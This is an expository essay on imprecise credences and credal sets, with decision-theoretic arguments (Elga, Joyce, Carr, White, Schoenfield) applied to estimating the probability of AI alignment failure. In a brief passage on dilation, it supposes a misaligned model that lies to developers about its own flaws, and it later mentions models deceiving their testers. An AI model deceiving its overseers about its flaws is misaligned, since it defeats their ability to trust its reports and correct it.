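Some defenders of precise credences think the principle of indifference gives them a number for the urn with the unknown ratio. The principle says that someone with no reason to think any of several possibilities more likely than another should give them all equal credence. That urn has two possible colours, so black gets 1/2. For the urn of unknown colours, though, the answer depends on how the onlooker lists the possibilities. Black gets 1/2 if the list is "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if the list is the eleven basic colour words of English.

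*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) defends precise credences but gives an example in which no list looks natural. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is it that the next object is toothpaste? Nothing about the bag supports a number the way thousands of tosses of a coin, 83% of them heads, clearly support a credence of about 0.83 in heads.

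The best-known difficulty comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) includes a version of it in an appendix written mostly by Jesse Clifton. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long, and nobody knows anything else about them. Spreading credence evenly over the possible lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has sides of at most half a metre. But these are exactly the cubes whose faces have an area of at most a quarter of a square metre, and spreading credence evenly over areas gives 1/4. Doing the same with volumes gives 1/8. Averaging the answers doesn't help, because one could also use the fourth power of the length, the fifth and so on without end, and there is no way to give infinitely many powers equal weight.

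Alignment difficulty raises the same problem. Suppose someone knows only that solving alignment would take between 1 and 100 years of research, and wants the probability that 10 years would be enough. Spreading credence evenly over the number of years gives 9/99, or about 9%. But the difficulty could also be described by the fraction of the problem that researchers solve each year, between 1/100 and 1. Ten years are enough if that fraction is at least 1/10, and spreading credence evenly over fractions gives 0.9/0.99, or about 91%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar pair of quantities in climate science, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. Both describe essentially the same thing, and one goes down as the other goes up.

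A defender of the principle can reply that some descriptions are more basic than others. If a machine in the factory sets the side length, and area and volume follow from it, length is the natural choice. This is a good reply when somebody knows how the machine works, but much of the answer then comes from that knowledge, just as it comes from the matching coins in Joyce's example. Nobody has comparable knowledge of whether years or yearly fractions are the basic measure of alignment difficulty. A credal set can include both answers, along with every other distribution the evidence allows.

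### The weight and the balance of evidence

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes observed that new evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but either way it gives people more to base their conclusion on. Joyce calls the amount of evidence its "weight" and the direction it points its "balance". Suppose someone has seen one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and has never seen a second coin tossed. Their evidence is equally balanced between heads and tails for both coins, so if they have precise credences, they will probably give heads 0.5 in each case. But their evidence about the first coin has much more weight. A credal set can represent this difference, because its members can all give heads a probability at or near 0.5 for the first coin and probabilities ranging from 0 to 1 for the second.

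People with precise credences can represent the weight of evidence too, through how easily their credences change. Suppose someone starts by spreading their credence evenly over every possible bias. If the untested coin then lands heads three times in a row, their credence in heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the tested coin has already landed heads exactly 50 times in 100, the same three heads raise it only to about 0.51. This is a good reply to the complaint that precise credences ignore weight, but it doesn't explain why anyone would rather bet on the tested coin. Before the three heads, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth $0.50 to this person for either coin.

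Joyce has another objection to spreading credence evenly over the coin's possible biases. This makes every number of heads in 100 tosses equally likely, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. The probability of rolling a one with a fair die is 1/6, which is 1/606 lower. Someone who knows nothing about the coin must therefore think that a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads is slightly better than the same bet on the die. Carr replies that this person can doubt whether the evidence supports 17/101, and so doubt whether betting on the die would be a mistake. But Carr also suggests, as the most conservative view, that people should choose bets based on their credences in the outcomes, not on their opinions about whether those credences are rational. On that view, the person must still bet on the coin.

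If a credence in failure runs from 0.02 to 0.60, the lower probability of failure is 0.02 and the lower probability of success is 0.40. These add up to 0.42, and the remaining 0.58 is the width of the range. One can think of the width as the part of the question that the evidence leaves open, and for a precise credence it is always 0. The width doesn't show how much evidence there is, because a wide range for alignment failure could come from a lack of evidence or from a large amount of conflicting evidence. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses describe a coin, and one reports that it favours heads while the other reports that it favours tails. Someone who has heard both has more evidence than someone who has heard neither, but may still need a wide range.

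### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single probability can explain. In one version, someone draws a marble from the same urn of ninety, and a winning bet pays $1.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $1 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| On blue | $0 | $1 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| On red or yellow | $1 | $0 | $1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| On blue or yellow | $0 | $1 | $1 | 2/3 |

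Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on blue, and also prefer the bet on blue or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Suppose they are maximizing expected value with precise credences *r*, *b* and *y* in the three colours. Preferring red to blue means that *r* is greater than *b*. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that *b* + *y* is greater than *r* + *y*, so *b* is greater than *r*, which contradicts the first condition.

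The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If the marble is yellow, the bets on red and on blue both pay nothing, and the other two bets both pay $1. By Savage's principle, people should therefore ignore yellow in each comparison. Both comparisons then become the same choice between red and blue, so people should favour the same colour each time.

The pattern makes sense with a credal set. In each pair, people choose the bet whose probability of winning they know. The bet on red wins with probability 1/3, whereas the bet on blue might have no chance. The bet on blue or yellow wins with probability 2/3, whereas the bet on red or yellow might win with only 1/3. The set alone doesn't require anyone to avoid unknown odds, so a full explanation also needs a decision rule. But no probability function fits both choices, so, as the philosopher Katie Steele points out, they can't come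 from a precise credence that people merely have trouble identifying.

Many experiments have found Ellsberg's pattern, but some suggest that it is rarer than researchers assume. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein attribute the pattern to suspicion. In real life, people who offer bets often know something that the other side doesn't, or have fixed the odds. Someone who brings that suspicion into the laboratory may expect few blue marbles when offered a bet on blue and many when offered a bet against it, and so could make both choices while holding precise probabilities. Defenders of precision can also say that the choices are a mistake. Ellsberg's urn shows that credal sets can represent a common and understandable attitude to unknown odds, but the claim that this attitude is rational still depends on the evidential argument.

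### The test of small improvements

Adding a dollar to a prize, as in the earlier test, can show whether someone is indifferent between two bets or undecided. Suppose one bet pays $100 if alignment fails, and another pays $100 if the winning ticket in a fair 1,000-ticket lottery is numbered from 1 to 300. The lottery bet has an expected value of $30. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.3 in failure is indifferent between them. Raising the lottery prize to $101 raises that bet's expected value to $30.30, so they prefer it.

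For someone whose credence in failure runs from 0.02 to 0.60, the bet on failure is worth anything from $2 to $60. If the lottery's value rises from $30 to $30.30, some members of the credal set still favour the bet and others the lottery. Every member would favour the lottery only if its prize were more than $200, and every member would favour the bet only if the prize were less than about $6.67. This test distinguishes indecision from indifference, because the two attitudes lead to different patterns over several choices. That is a reply to the economists and philosophers who equate them on the grounds that a person who has to choose will pick one option in either case.

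The test can mislead, because people also hesitate for other reasons. Someone with a precise credence who can't tell whether it is 0.29 or 0.31 may be just as unsure after the extra dollar. Their credence still makes one of the bets better, even if they can't work out which. Someone with a range has no single credence that could settle the choice.

DiGiovanni applies the same idea to small additions of evidence, in an example about whether pausing AI development would reduce risk. Someone who thinks failure and success are equally likely will change their mind on any evidence, however slight. But if their credence in failure runs from 0.02 to 0.60, they will judge failure more likely than success only when the lowest member of the set rises above 0.5. That takes evidence more than 49 times as likely if alignment will fail as if it won't. Weaker evidence still updates every member of the set,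 but it doesn't settle which outcome is more likely.

### What an imprecise credence is not

People often give a range when their belief is really precise. One reason is poor introspection, which could explain Hinton's "10% to 20%". Better introspection would narrow such a range to a single value, but it wouldn't narrow an indeterminate belief, which has no single value. Levi distinguished the two cases, though he confusingly used the word "imprecise" for the first.

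A credence that is likely to change is also different from an imprecise one. Someone with a credence of 0.10 in failure may know that next month's test report will change it. In the earlier example, it has a 24% chance of rising to 0.25 and a 76% chance of falling to about 0.05. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.10, the person's current credence. More thought can change a credence in the same way. The AI researcher Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, often expects his own credences to vary wildly over time and sees no need to give up precise probabilities for that reason.

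Rounding a precise credence is simpler than holding an imprecise one. A forecaster who says "about 10%" may have calculated 9.7% and rounded it to avoid suggesting too much accuracy, and could give the original figure if asked.

A credal set is most easily confused with a probability distribution over probabilities. An entrant in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk produced such a distribution by surveying 42 readers of online forums that discuss the subject. Respondents gave probabilities for six steps towards a catastrophe in which an AI outside human control permanently disempowers humanity. A computer model then picked one answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and did this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The ordinary mean was around 15%. The essay's central estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the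 odds, an average that very low values affect much more.

Which of these figures matters depends on the question. Imagine drawing a coin at random from a bag and tossing it, where nine of the coins have tails on both sides and one has heads on both sides. The median chance of heads is 0, because most of the coins can't land heads. But the mean is 0.1, so $0.10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Likewise, someone who accepts the essay's distribution should have a credence of about 15% in the catastrophe and use it to calculate expected values. Suppose a precaution does 5 units of harm but would prevent a catastrophe that does 100 units. Its expected benefit is then 15 units, but someone who used 1.6% would calculate a benefit of only 1.6 units and wrongly reject it.

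The median, just under 3%, is useful for a different purpose: judging whether the risk is more likely than not to be low. This could matter to a funder who can pay for research into the risk before deciding on expensive precautions. If the research will probably show that the precautions are unnecessary, it may be worth doing first. However, the "worlds" in this model are combinations of survey answers, and the model treats a person's answers to different steps as unrelated. If people who give high answers to one step also tend to give high answers to the others, and this pattern reflects a real link between the steps, the mean should be higher.

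A credal set built from the same 5,000 results would include the very low and very high figures but no weights for how likely each is to be right, so it would have no mean or median. Anyone who added weights could calculate an average and return to a single number.

### Whether the endpoints are arbitrary

A person who gives a range from 0.02 to 0.60 may object that the evidence doesn't support a credence of 0.10 any better than 0.09. Carr points out that the same objection applies to the range, because the evidence doesn't support ending it at 0.60 any better than at 0.61.

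Carr considers several answers. One is that many different ranges are permissible. But a defender of precise credences can equally accept that many different numbers are permissible, so this answer gives ranges no advantage. Another is that the range should run from 0 to 1 whenever people don't know the chances. Carr argues that the range would then be 0 to 1 for almost everything, because people rarely know the chance of an uncertain event, even of a coin landing heads.

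Carr thinks the most promising answer is that ranges have blurred edges. A defender could represent this by giving some probabilities in the set more weight than others. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for 0.02, 0.4 for 0.10 and 0.1 for 0.60. The weighted average is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.11, and the person can use it to make decisions. But Carr thinks these weights are just the person's credences about which probability the evidence supports. If so, the person has precise credences after all, together with some uncertainty about what it is rational to believe.

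Carr accepts that the evidence may fail to settle which credence is rational, but denies that this calls for an imprecise credence. She compares the situation to a promise to pay someone £100 if they wear neon yellow trousers. If the trousers are a borderline case of neon yellow, it may be unclear whether the promiser owes the money, but it doesn't follow that the promiser should pay half. Carr declines to say which precise credence a person should have when the evidence is unclear, because on her view a rational person suspends judgment about that question. Her view therefore allows a precise credence that alignment will fail, but doesn't specify which one.

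DiGiovanni agrees that exact endpoints are arbitrary, but distinguishes two sources of arbitrariness. The first is using exact mathematics to describe a vague belief, which affects ranges and single numbers alike. The second is favouring one way of weighing the evidence over another without a reason. DiGiovanni argues that only a single number requires this second kind, so a range is less arbitrary overall. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, makes vagueness part of the model by combining precise and imprecise probabilities in a single account of credences that are vague to some degree.

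DiGiovanni also doubts that people have the weights Carr's argument needs. Someone who can't decide how to balance the considerations for and against alignment failure often can't decide how much weight each probability deserves either. If they had to name weights, they could, but this would show only that they prefer those weights to other exact ones. They might still think it better to give none. Equal weights bring back the problem of the cube factory, because the average depends on the scale used. Spreading weight evenly over the range from 0.02 to 0.60 gives an average of 0.31. Spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the step from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as much as the step from 0.20 to 0.40, gives about 0.17.

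This reply succeeds against the claim that every range already contains a hidden single number, but it doesn't show that imprecise credences are ever required, because Carr can say that an ideally rational person would have definite weights. When a reader objected that the boundaries of a range are still arbitrary, DiGiovanni conceded that there is no objective rule for drawing them. He relies on the intuition that ranges should be narrower when there is more evidence. Carr has a different intuition, and neither has an argument that the other must accept.

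An arbitrary endpoint often matters less than an arbitrary point. The precaution that costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100 is worth taking at any credence above 0.05. Moving the ends of the range from 0.02 and 0.60 to 0.03 and 0.50 makes no difference, because 0.05 is still inside the range. But someone who has to choose a single number from that range might choose 0.03 and reject the precaution, or choose 0.10 and take it. Endpoints matter more when the critical value is close to one of them. If the precaution cost 2.5 units, the critical value would be 0.025. Someone whose range starts at 0.03 would then take it, but for someone whose range starts at 0.02, the comparison of expected values would remain unsettled.

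## Three objections to imprecise credences

A range may describe thin evidence better than a single number, but critics raise three objections. They argue that people with imprecise credences turn down free money, that they respond oddly to evidence, and that no way of scoring their beliefs for accuracy rewards honesty.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga admits that a range is tempting in cases like the stranger's bag, but he rejects it because he finds no acceptable account of how a person with a range should act. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

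| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Accept only bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Accept neither | $0 | $0 |

A bookmaker offers someone bet A, waits for an answer, and then offers bet B. The person knows this in advance, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H between the two offers. If they have a precise credence *p* in H, they expect to gain 15 − 25*p* dollars from A and 25*p* − 10 dollars from B. So A is worth taking if *p* is below 0.6, and B if *p* is above 0.4. Every value of *p* meets at least one of those conditions, so a person with a precise credence always accepts at least one bet.

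Now suppose the person's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected gain from A lies between −$5 and $12.50, and the expected gain from B between −$7.50 and $10. When a bet's expected gain is positive on some credences in the set and negative on others, it seems natural that the person may either accept or refuse it. But then they may refuse both A and B and end up with nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed them $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that, though he concedes that he has no further argument for this premise. A bookmaker can construct a similar pair of bets for any range.

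Levi, one of the main defenders of probability ranges, accepts that someone may refuse both bets, because he thinks a person need not favour the same probability in two separate decisions. Most defenders want a decision rule that forbids refusing both, but Elga argues that every such rule fails.

One possible rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 0.45. Under this rule, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. But if the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how the same evidence could justify a price of exactly $45. The midpoint rule gives the right answer about the two bets, but using it means abandoning the original reason for having a range.

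Another proposal is that people's credence ranges narrow when they act. After refusing A, someone's range would narrow to 0.6 to 0.8, so they would accept B. Elga objects that this makes people change their minds without evidence. If it's permissible to wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket this morning, putting on the poncho shouldn't make anyone more confident that it will rain.

A defender could instead require people to make plans and stick to them, or could judge whole sequences of choices, so that refusing both bets is irrational even though each refusal is permissible. Elga argues against both proposals using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has already refused A and must now decide about B. In another, she is only ever offered B. Her opinion about the rain is the same in both situations, and so are the monetary consequences of accepting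 B and of refusing it. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one situation and leave it optional in the other. If breaking a plan costs her nothing, he thinks a bare rule against doing so is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, also finds problems with avoiding exploitation by sticking to plans. Some philosophers disagree, because people who keep to their plans often do better by their own standards than people who reconsider at every step.

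### Looking ahead to the second bet

The most discussed reply uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected value is −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B, so someone following maximin would refuse either bet if it were offered alone. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, considers a person who looks ahead. After accepting A, they would accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, whereas A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. After refusing A, they would refuse B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50 and refusing it leaves them with $0. Someone who knows this about themselves is choosing between both bets and neither when the bookmaker offers A, so they accept A and then B.

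In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) conceded that maximin escapes his argument. He added that the rule has other drawbacks. For example, it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

The escape depends on what people know about their own future choices. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that maximin forbids refusing both bets if people are certain that they will choose rationally later, know their own beliefs, and remember what they did. Chandler also points out that the usual ban on dominated options doesn't apply, because the person never faces a direct choice between both bets and neither. The buyer of the 200 tickets, by contrast, could look at the whole offer before choosing.

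More permissive rules fail even under Chandler's conditions. Suppose a rule permits any option that at least one member of the credal set ranks highest, and the person thinks they are equally likely to accept or refuse B whatever they do about A. The member with credence 0.8 then expects $0 from accepting A and $5 from refusing it, so refusing A is permissible. When B is offered, the member with credence 0.1 favours refusing it, so the rule permits refusing both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges of credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them.

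Mahtani doubts that people with imprecise credences can predict their own choices. Someone with a wide range of probabilities for rain in London on some distant New Year's Day might, on a whim, pay $0.45 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and could just as easily have refused. She compares this to guessing whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets. If people with imprecise credences are typically this unstable, maximin misdescribes the people it was supposed to help, because it assumes that they respond to each bet in a fixed and predictable way.

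This is a good objection to maximin as a description of ordinary people, but a weaker one to maximin as advice. A ministry could adopt maximin as a written policy and predict its later decisions quite well, even if its officials would have wavered without it. Mahtani thinks that the planning and sequence proposals survive her argument, although they still face Elga's case of Sally. She also points out a problem with requiring precision. Nearly everyone's betting is unstable in this way, so if rational people never waver, almost everyone is irrational. Elga could reply that they only fall short of an ideal, but an ideal that nobody meets doesn't explain why refusing both bets seems foolish even by everyday standards.

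Another response is to treat imprecision as a kind of vagueness, like the vagueness of "tall". Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are understood this way.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Elga's paper on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Grilo agrees with Elga. He therefore isn't worried by DiGiovanni's argument that possibilities nobody has thought of leave people with no impartial reason to prefer one action to another, because that argument relies on ranges of probabilities.

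Some commenters replied that anyone who knows B is coming has four plans to choose from and can rule out "neither", because "both" is better whatever happens. That shows which plans are acceptable, but someone who plans to refuse A and accept B still needs a reason to follow through when B arrives. Another commenter suggested accepting A at once, to remove any chance of ending up with nothing. But someone who accepts A and then refuses B loses $10 if H is true. Accepting A is clearly better only for someone who expects to accept B after accepting A, and to refuse B after refusing A. Maximin gives people a reason to expect this of themselves, but a permissive rule does not.

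During the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, from 17 to 23 August 2026, contributors debated DiGiovanni's argument. Several accepted his probability ranges and objected only to the rule he uses to turn them into choices.

Defenders of ranges therefore have to adopt a stricter rule such as maximin, let earlier choices affect what is rational later, or agree with Levi that refusing both bets is acceptable. The problem can also arise outside betting. Suppose one safety programme gains 15 units if alignment is hard and loses 10 if it is not, while a second loses 10 if alignment is hard and gains 15 if it is not. A government whose credence that alignment is hard ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 might reject the first programme this year and the second next year, although running both would have guaranteed a gain of 5 units.

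But this problem arises only in a series of decisions. Someone who forms one judgment about AI risk and makes one choice never faces a second bet, and a government can guard against the problem by considering related proposals together. Even if Elga is right, his conclusion doesn't favour any particular estimate. He allows that people with the same evidence may rationally have different credences, as long as each is precise.

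### A coin with the answer painted on it

In 2010 Roger White published a puzzle about dilation, in which evidence makes a credence less precise. In a version about alignment, someone who knows whether alignment is hard paints over both sides of a fair coin. They write "alignment is hard" on one side and "alignment is not hard" on the other, putting the true sentence on the heads side. An onlooker knows this setup but not which sentence is true, and has a credence of 0.05 to 0.40 that alignment is hard. The coin lands with "alignment is hard" showing.

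This could happen if alignment is hard and the coin landed heads, or if alignment isn't hard and the coin landed tails. For the member of the credal set with credence 0.40 in "hard", the first case has probability 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the second has probability 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. That member's credence in heads is now 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. By the same calculation, the member with credence 0.05 in "hard" now has credence 0.05 in heads. The onlooker's credence in heads therefore spreads from exactly 0.5 to the range 0.05 to 0.40, while the credence that alignment is hard doesn't change. If "not hard" had landed face up, the credence in heads would have spread to the range 0.60 to 0.95.

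White finds this hard to believe. The onlooker knows the coin is fair and can't see which side is heads, so it seems that they should still give heads 0.5. But once "hard" is showing, the coin landed heads if and only if alignment is hard, so the two claims must have the same credence. Keeping heads at 0.5 would mean raising the credence in "hard" to 0.5, even though a coin toss can't reveal anything about alignment. White concludes that the onlooker shouldn't have had an imprecise credence in the first place.

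People with precise credences also have to revise their credence in heads. Someone whose credence in "hard" is 0.2 must lower their credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.2 if "hard" lands. The further puzzle for people with ranges is that they can know in advance that looking will leave them less definite about the coin, whatever they see. If their credence in "hard" runs from 0.02 to 0.60, their credence in heads spreads from 0.5 to 0.02–0.60 if "hard" lands and to 0.40–0.98 if "not hard" lands, and both ranges include the original 0.5.

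Joyce replies that the onlooker has learned something about this particular toss. Before that, the known chance was the best guide to whether the coin landed heads, because the coin had nothing to do with alignment. Now the onlooker knows that heads and "hard" are either both true or both false, so their uncertainty about alignment is also uncertainty about how the coin landed. They still know that the coin is fair, but this no longer settles what to believe about the toss.

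An example from AI safety makes Joyce's reply more persuasive. Suppose half of all training runs of a certain kind produce a model with a particular flaw, and developers ask a model from one of these runs whether it has the flaw. Suppose the model answers truthfully if it is aligned and falsely if it is not, and the developers' credence that it is aligned runs from 0.40 to 0.98. If the model says it has the flaw, their credence that it does changes from 0.5 to that same range. This seems reasonable, since they can trust the report only as far as they trust the model.

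Brett Topey answered Joyce in *Coin Flips, Credences and the Reflection Principle* (2012). Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle says, roughly, that people who know what credence they will rationally have tomorrow should already have it today. Suppose the onlooker's credence in "hard" runs from 0 to 1. Their credence in heads will then run from 0 to 1 after the coin lands, whichever sentence is face up. The principle implies that it should already do so, but they also know that the coin is fair, which calls for exactly 0.5. Topey argues that defenders must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept precise credences in White's case.

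Joyce denies that his account leads to inconsistency, and defenders can reply that the Reflection Principle holds for each member of the credal set. A member that gives "hard" a credence of 0.1 will give heads 0.1 if "hard" lands face up and 0.9 if "not hard" does. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 0.5. The range is the same after either result, but the members occupy different positions in it. The reply is reasonable if a person's belief is the whole credal set and not just its endpoints. However, it means that people can't apply the principle to the range they report, so they may know what range they will state tomorrow and still be right to state a different one today.

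### When free evidence is unwelcome

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who maximize expected value with precise credences never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they decide. This guarantee can fail for imprecise credences that dilate. Suppose the onlooker whose credence in "hard" runs from 0.02 to 0.60 can bet on the painted coin, winning $12 if it landed heads and losing $10 if it landed tails. Before looking, the bet has an expected value of exactly $1, so it is worth taking.

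If the onlooker looks first and sees "hard", the bet's lowest expected value is 0.02 × $12 − 0.98 × $10 = −$9.56. If they see "not hard", it is 0.40 × $12 − 0.60 × $10 = −$1.20. An onlooker using maximin therefore rejects the bet in both cases, and one who foresees this would pay up to $1 to avoid seeing the coin. Over 1,000 games with different coins and unrelated claims, an onlooker who looked each time and refused each bet separately would pass up about $1,000, because about half of the coins would have landed heads.

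Someone with a precise credence of 0.3 in "hard" would want to look first. They would bet only after seeing "not hard", which happens half the time and makes the bet worth $5.40. The expected value of looking first is therefore $2.70, compared with $1 for betting straight away. But an imprecise credence doesn't always make evidence unwelcome. If the onlooker's range were 0.05 to 0.40, maximin would also recommend betting only after "not hard", and the lowest expected value of looking first would be $1.60.

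The first onlooker could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to take the bet whatever the coin shows. That plan has an expected value of $1 under every member of the credal set. But when the coin lands "hard", following maximin would mean breaking the plan, so this solution depends on the same commitment to earlier plans that Elga rejects in Sally's case.

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) uses a similar set-up against a wider group of people. Suppose someone dislikes unknown odds. They prefer a ticket on heads to a ticket on "alignment is hard", and a ticket on tails to a ticket on "alignment is not hard". All four tickets have the same prize. They are about to learn whether the coin matches the truth, meaning that either it landed heads and alignment is hard, or it landed tails and alignment is not hard.

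If they match, the tickets on heads and on "hard" are equally good, and so are the tickets on tails and on "not hard". If they don't match, "hard" pays exactly when tails does, and "not hard" pays exactly when heads does. Suppose that, after learning of a mismatch, the person would not prefer the ticket on heads to the ticket on tails. Then the ticket on "hard" will be at least as good as the ticket on heads whatever they learn, although today they prefer the ticket on heads. If they would instead prefer the ticket on heads to the ticket on tails, the ticket on "not hard" will be at least as good as the ticket on tails whatever they learn, although today they prefer the ticket on tails.

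Elga and Gustafsson argue that anyone who can foresee such a reversal is open to a money pump, a series of offers that leads people to give up for nothing something they could have kept for free. The argument assumes that people can always rank their options and that they ignore possibilities ruled out by what they have learned. Unlike the defence of maximin in the case of the two bets, it doesn't assume that people can predict their own later choices in detail. People who use maximin can rank all their options, so the argument threatens the rule that Elga had conceded in 2012. It doesn't apply to people with incomplete preferences, but Gustafsson argues separately that they are also vulnerable to money pumps.

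Defenders who use maximin must therefore accept that it is sometimes rational to pay to avoid information, or stop judging each choice only by what can still happen. This could matter more than the two bets for someone judging AI risk, because research and testing are meant to provide evidence before a decision. It would be worrying if a government had a reason to refuse a free safety test.

This doesn't happen with the earlier precaution against alignment failure, which was worth taking at any credence above 0.05. The upper end of the range stays far above 0.05 whatever the testers find, so under maximin the government takes the precaution anyway, and the test neither helps nor harms it. Evidence becomes unwelcome when it links a quantity with known odds to one with unknown odds, as the painted coin does, and the person can't commit to a plan. This could happen with AI systems that report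 on their own flaws, but that isn't a general reason to avoid alignment research. A person who has already seen the available evidence and has only one decision left can't lose anything this way.

### Scoring a range

Squared error, the measure used in the accuracy argument, is strictly proper, which means it gives people with precise credences a reason to report them honestly. Defenders of imprecise credences would like a score that gives people the same reason to report ranges honestly, but the obvious candidates don't.

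Suppose the penalty for a range is the average of the squared errors at its two ends. For the range from 0.05 to 0.40, the penalty is about 0.63 if the claim is true and 0.08 if it is false. The midpoint, 0.225, has lower penalties in both cases, about 0.60 and 0.05. Scoring only the end closest to the truth instead favors the widest range, because anyone could avoid a penalty by reporting 0 to 1.

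In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper score for imprecise forecasts exists if every score is a single real number. A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose a rule uses squared error for precise forecasts and gives some range a penalty of 0.36 if the claim is true. A precise credence of 0.4 gets the same penalty if the claim is true and 0.16 if it is false. There are three possibilities for the range's penalty when the claim is false:

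- If it is more than 0.16, the precise credence of 0.4 is never less accurate than the range and is sometimes more accurate.
- If it is less than 0.16, a person whose credence is exactly 0.4 would do better by reporting the range dishonestly.
- If it is exactly 0.16, the range and 0.4 always get the same penalty, so the rule gives nobody a reason to report one instead of the other.

The same problem arises for any other penalty between 0 and 1, because some precise credence always matches it when the claim is true. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, however, found a way to reward honest ranges by scoring each forecast with more than one number. Their method compares forecasts on one score and uses another only to break ties, and it works for people who follow maximin or a related decision rule.

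Miriam Schoenfield's *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017) shows that, under plausible conditions on how to measure accuracy, a person can replace any imprecise credence with a precise one that is at least as accurate whatever the truth is. Someone who cares only about accuracy therefore can't be required to have imprecise credences. Schoenfield argues that even permitting them is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy alone. If thin evidence does call for imprecise credences, the requirement must come from something other than the pursuit of accuracy.

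Defenders can accept this and say that beliefs should also fit the evidence, as the case of the three urns suggested. They must then give up the idea that accuracy alone determines which beliefs are rational. That is awkward for Joyce, who has defended both the accuracy argument and imprecise credences. Defenders could also deny that a single number can measure the accuracy of a range, but then accuracy will often fail to rank one belief above another.

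Recent work has made honest reporting of ranges look more feasible, though it hasn't overturned the impossibility result. In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* (2024), Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson evaluate a range relative to a particular decision problem and a model of how the data arise. They find that good scores and good calibration go together for precise forecasts, but an imprecise forecast can have one without the other. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet propose that the decision-maker first tell the forecaster which methods might be used to combine the probabilities in the set, such as averaging them or taking the worst case. The forecaster can then work out which report would score best under each method. Choosing the method at random gives the forecaster a reason to report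 the whole set honestly, since a single number would suit only one method.

These schemes could help an institute that asks experts for ranges on questions it can check within a few years, such as whether a new model will deceive its testers. The institute would have to decide in advance how it might use the answers. The schemes don't determine what range an expert should hold, and they don't work for forecasts of human extinction, because forecasters who predicted it correctly could not be paid afterwards.

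Ranges have also done worse than precise credences in simulated betting. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which players see four tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. Each test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and players remember the earlier tosses. In the tests so far, a player who started with equal credence in every possible bias did better than the players who used ranges.

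This is evidence that a flat prior can be useful even when the evidence doesn't single it out. But the coin's bias stays the same, and the players soon have hundreds of tosses to learn from, so a poor starting point does little harm. People judging whether alignment will fail have no comparable series of past cases. Schoenfield's argument still applies to them because it doesn't depend on repetition, but it only guarantees that some precise credence is at least as accurate as their range. Which credence that is depends on how they measure accuracy. If the penalty for a range is the average of the squared errors at its two ends, the midpoint does better than the range from 0.05 to 0.40. If the penalty is the squared error at the end further from the truth, every number from 0.05 to 0.40 is at least as accurate as the range, including both 0.10 and 0.30.

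## Knightian uncertainty, deep uncertainty and measures of ignorance

A person with a credal set may be unsure which probabilities are right, but they still need a complete list of the possibilities and a value for each outcome. Some accounts of uncertainty drop one or both of those requirements. Others try to measure directly how much a person doesn't know.

### Knight and Keynes

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three kinds of probability judgment by the evidence behind them. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. An insurer can't calculate the chance that a building will burn down, but can count the fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because no group of past cases is similar enough. Knight called the manufacturer's judgment an estimate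 and used "uncertainty" for situations of this kind.

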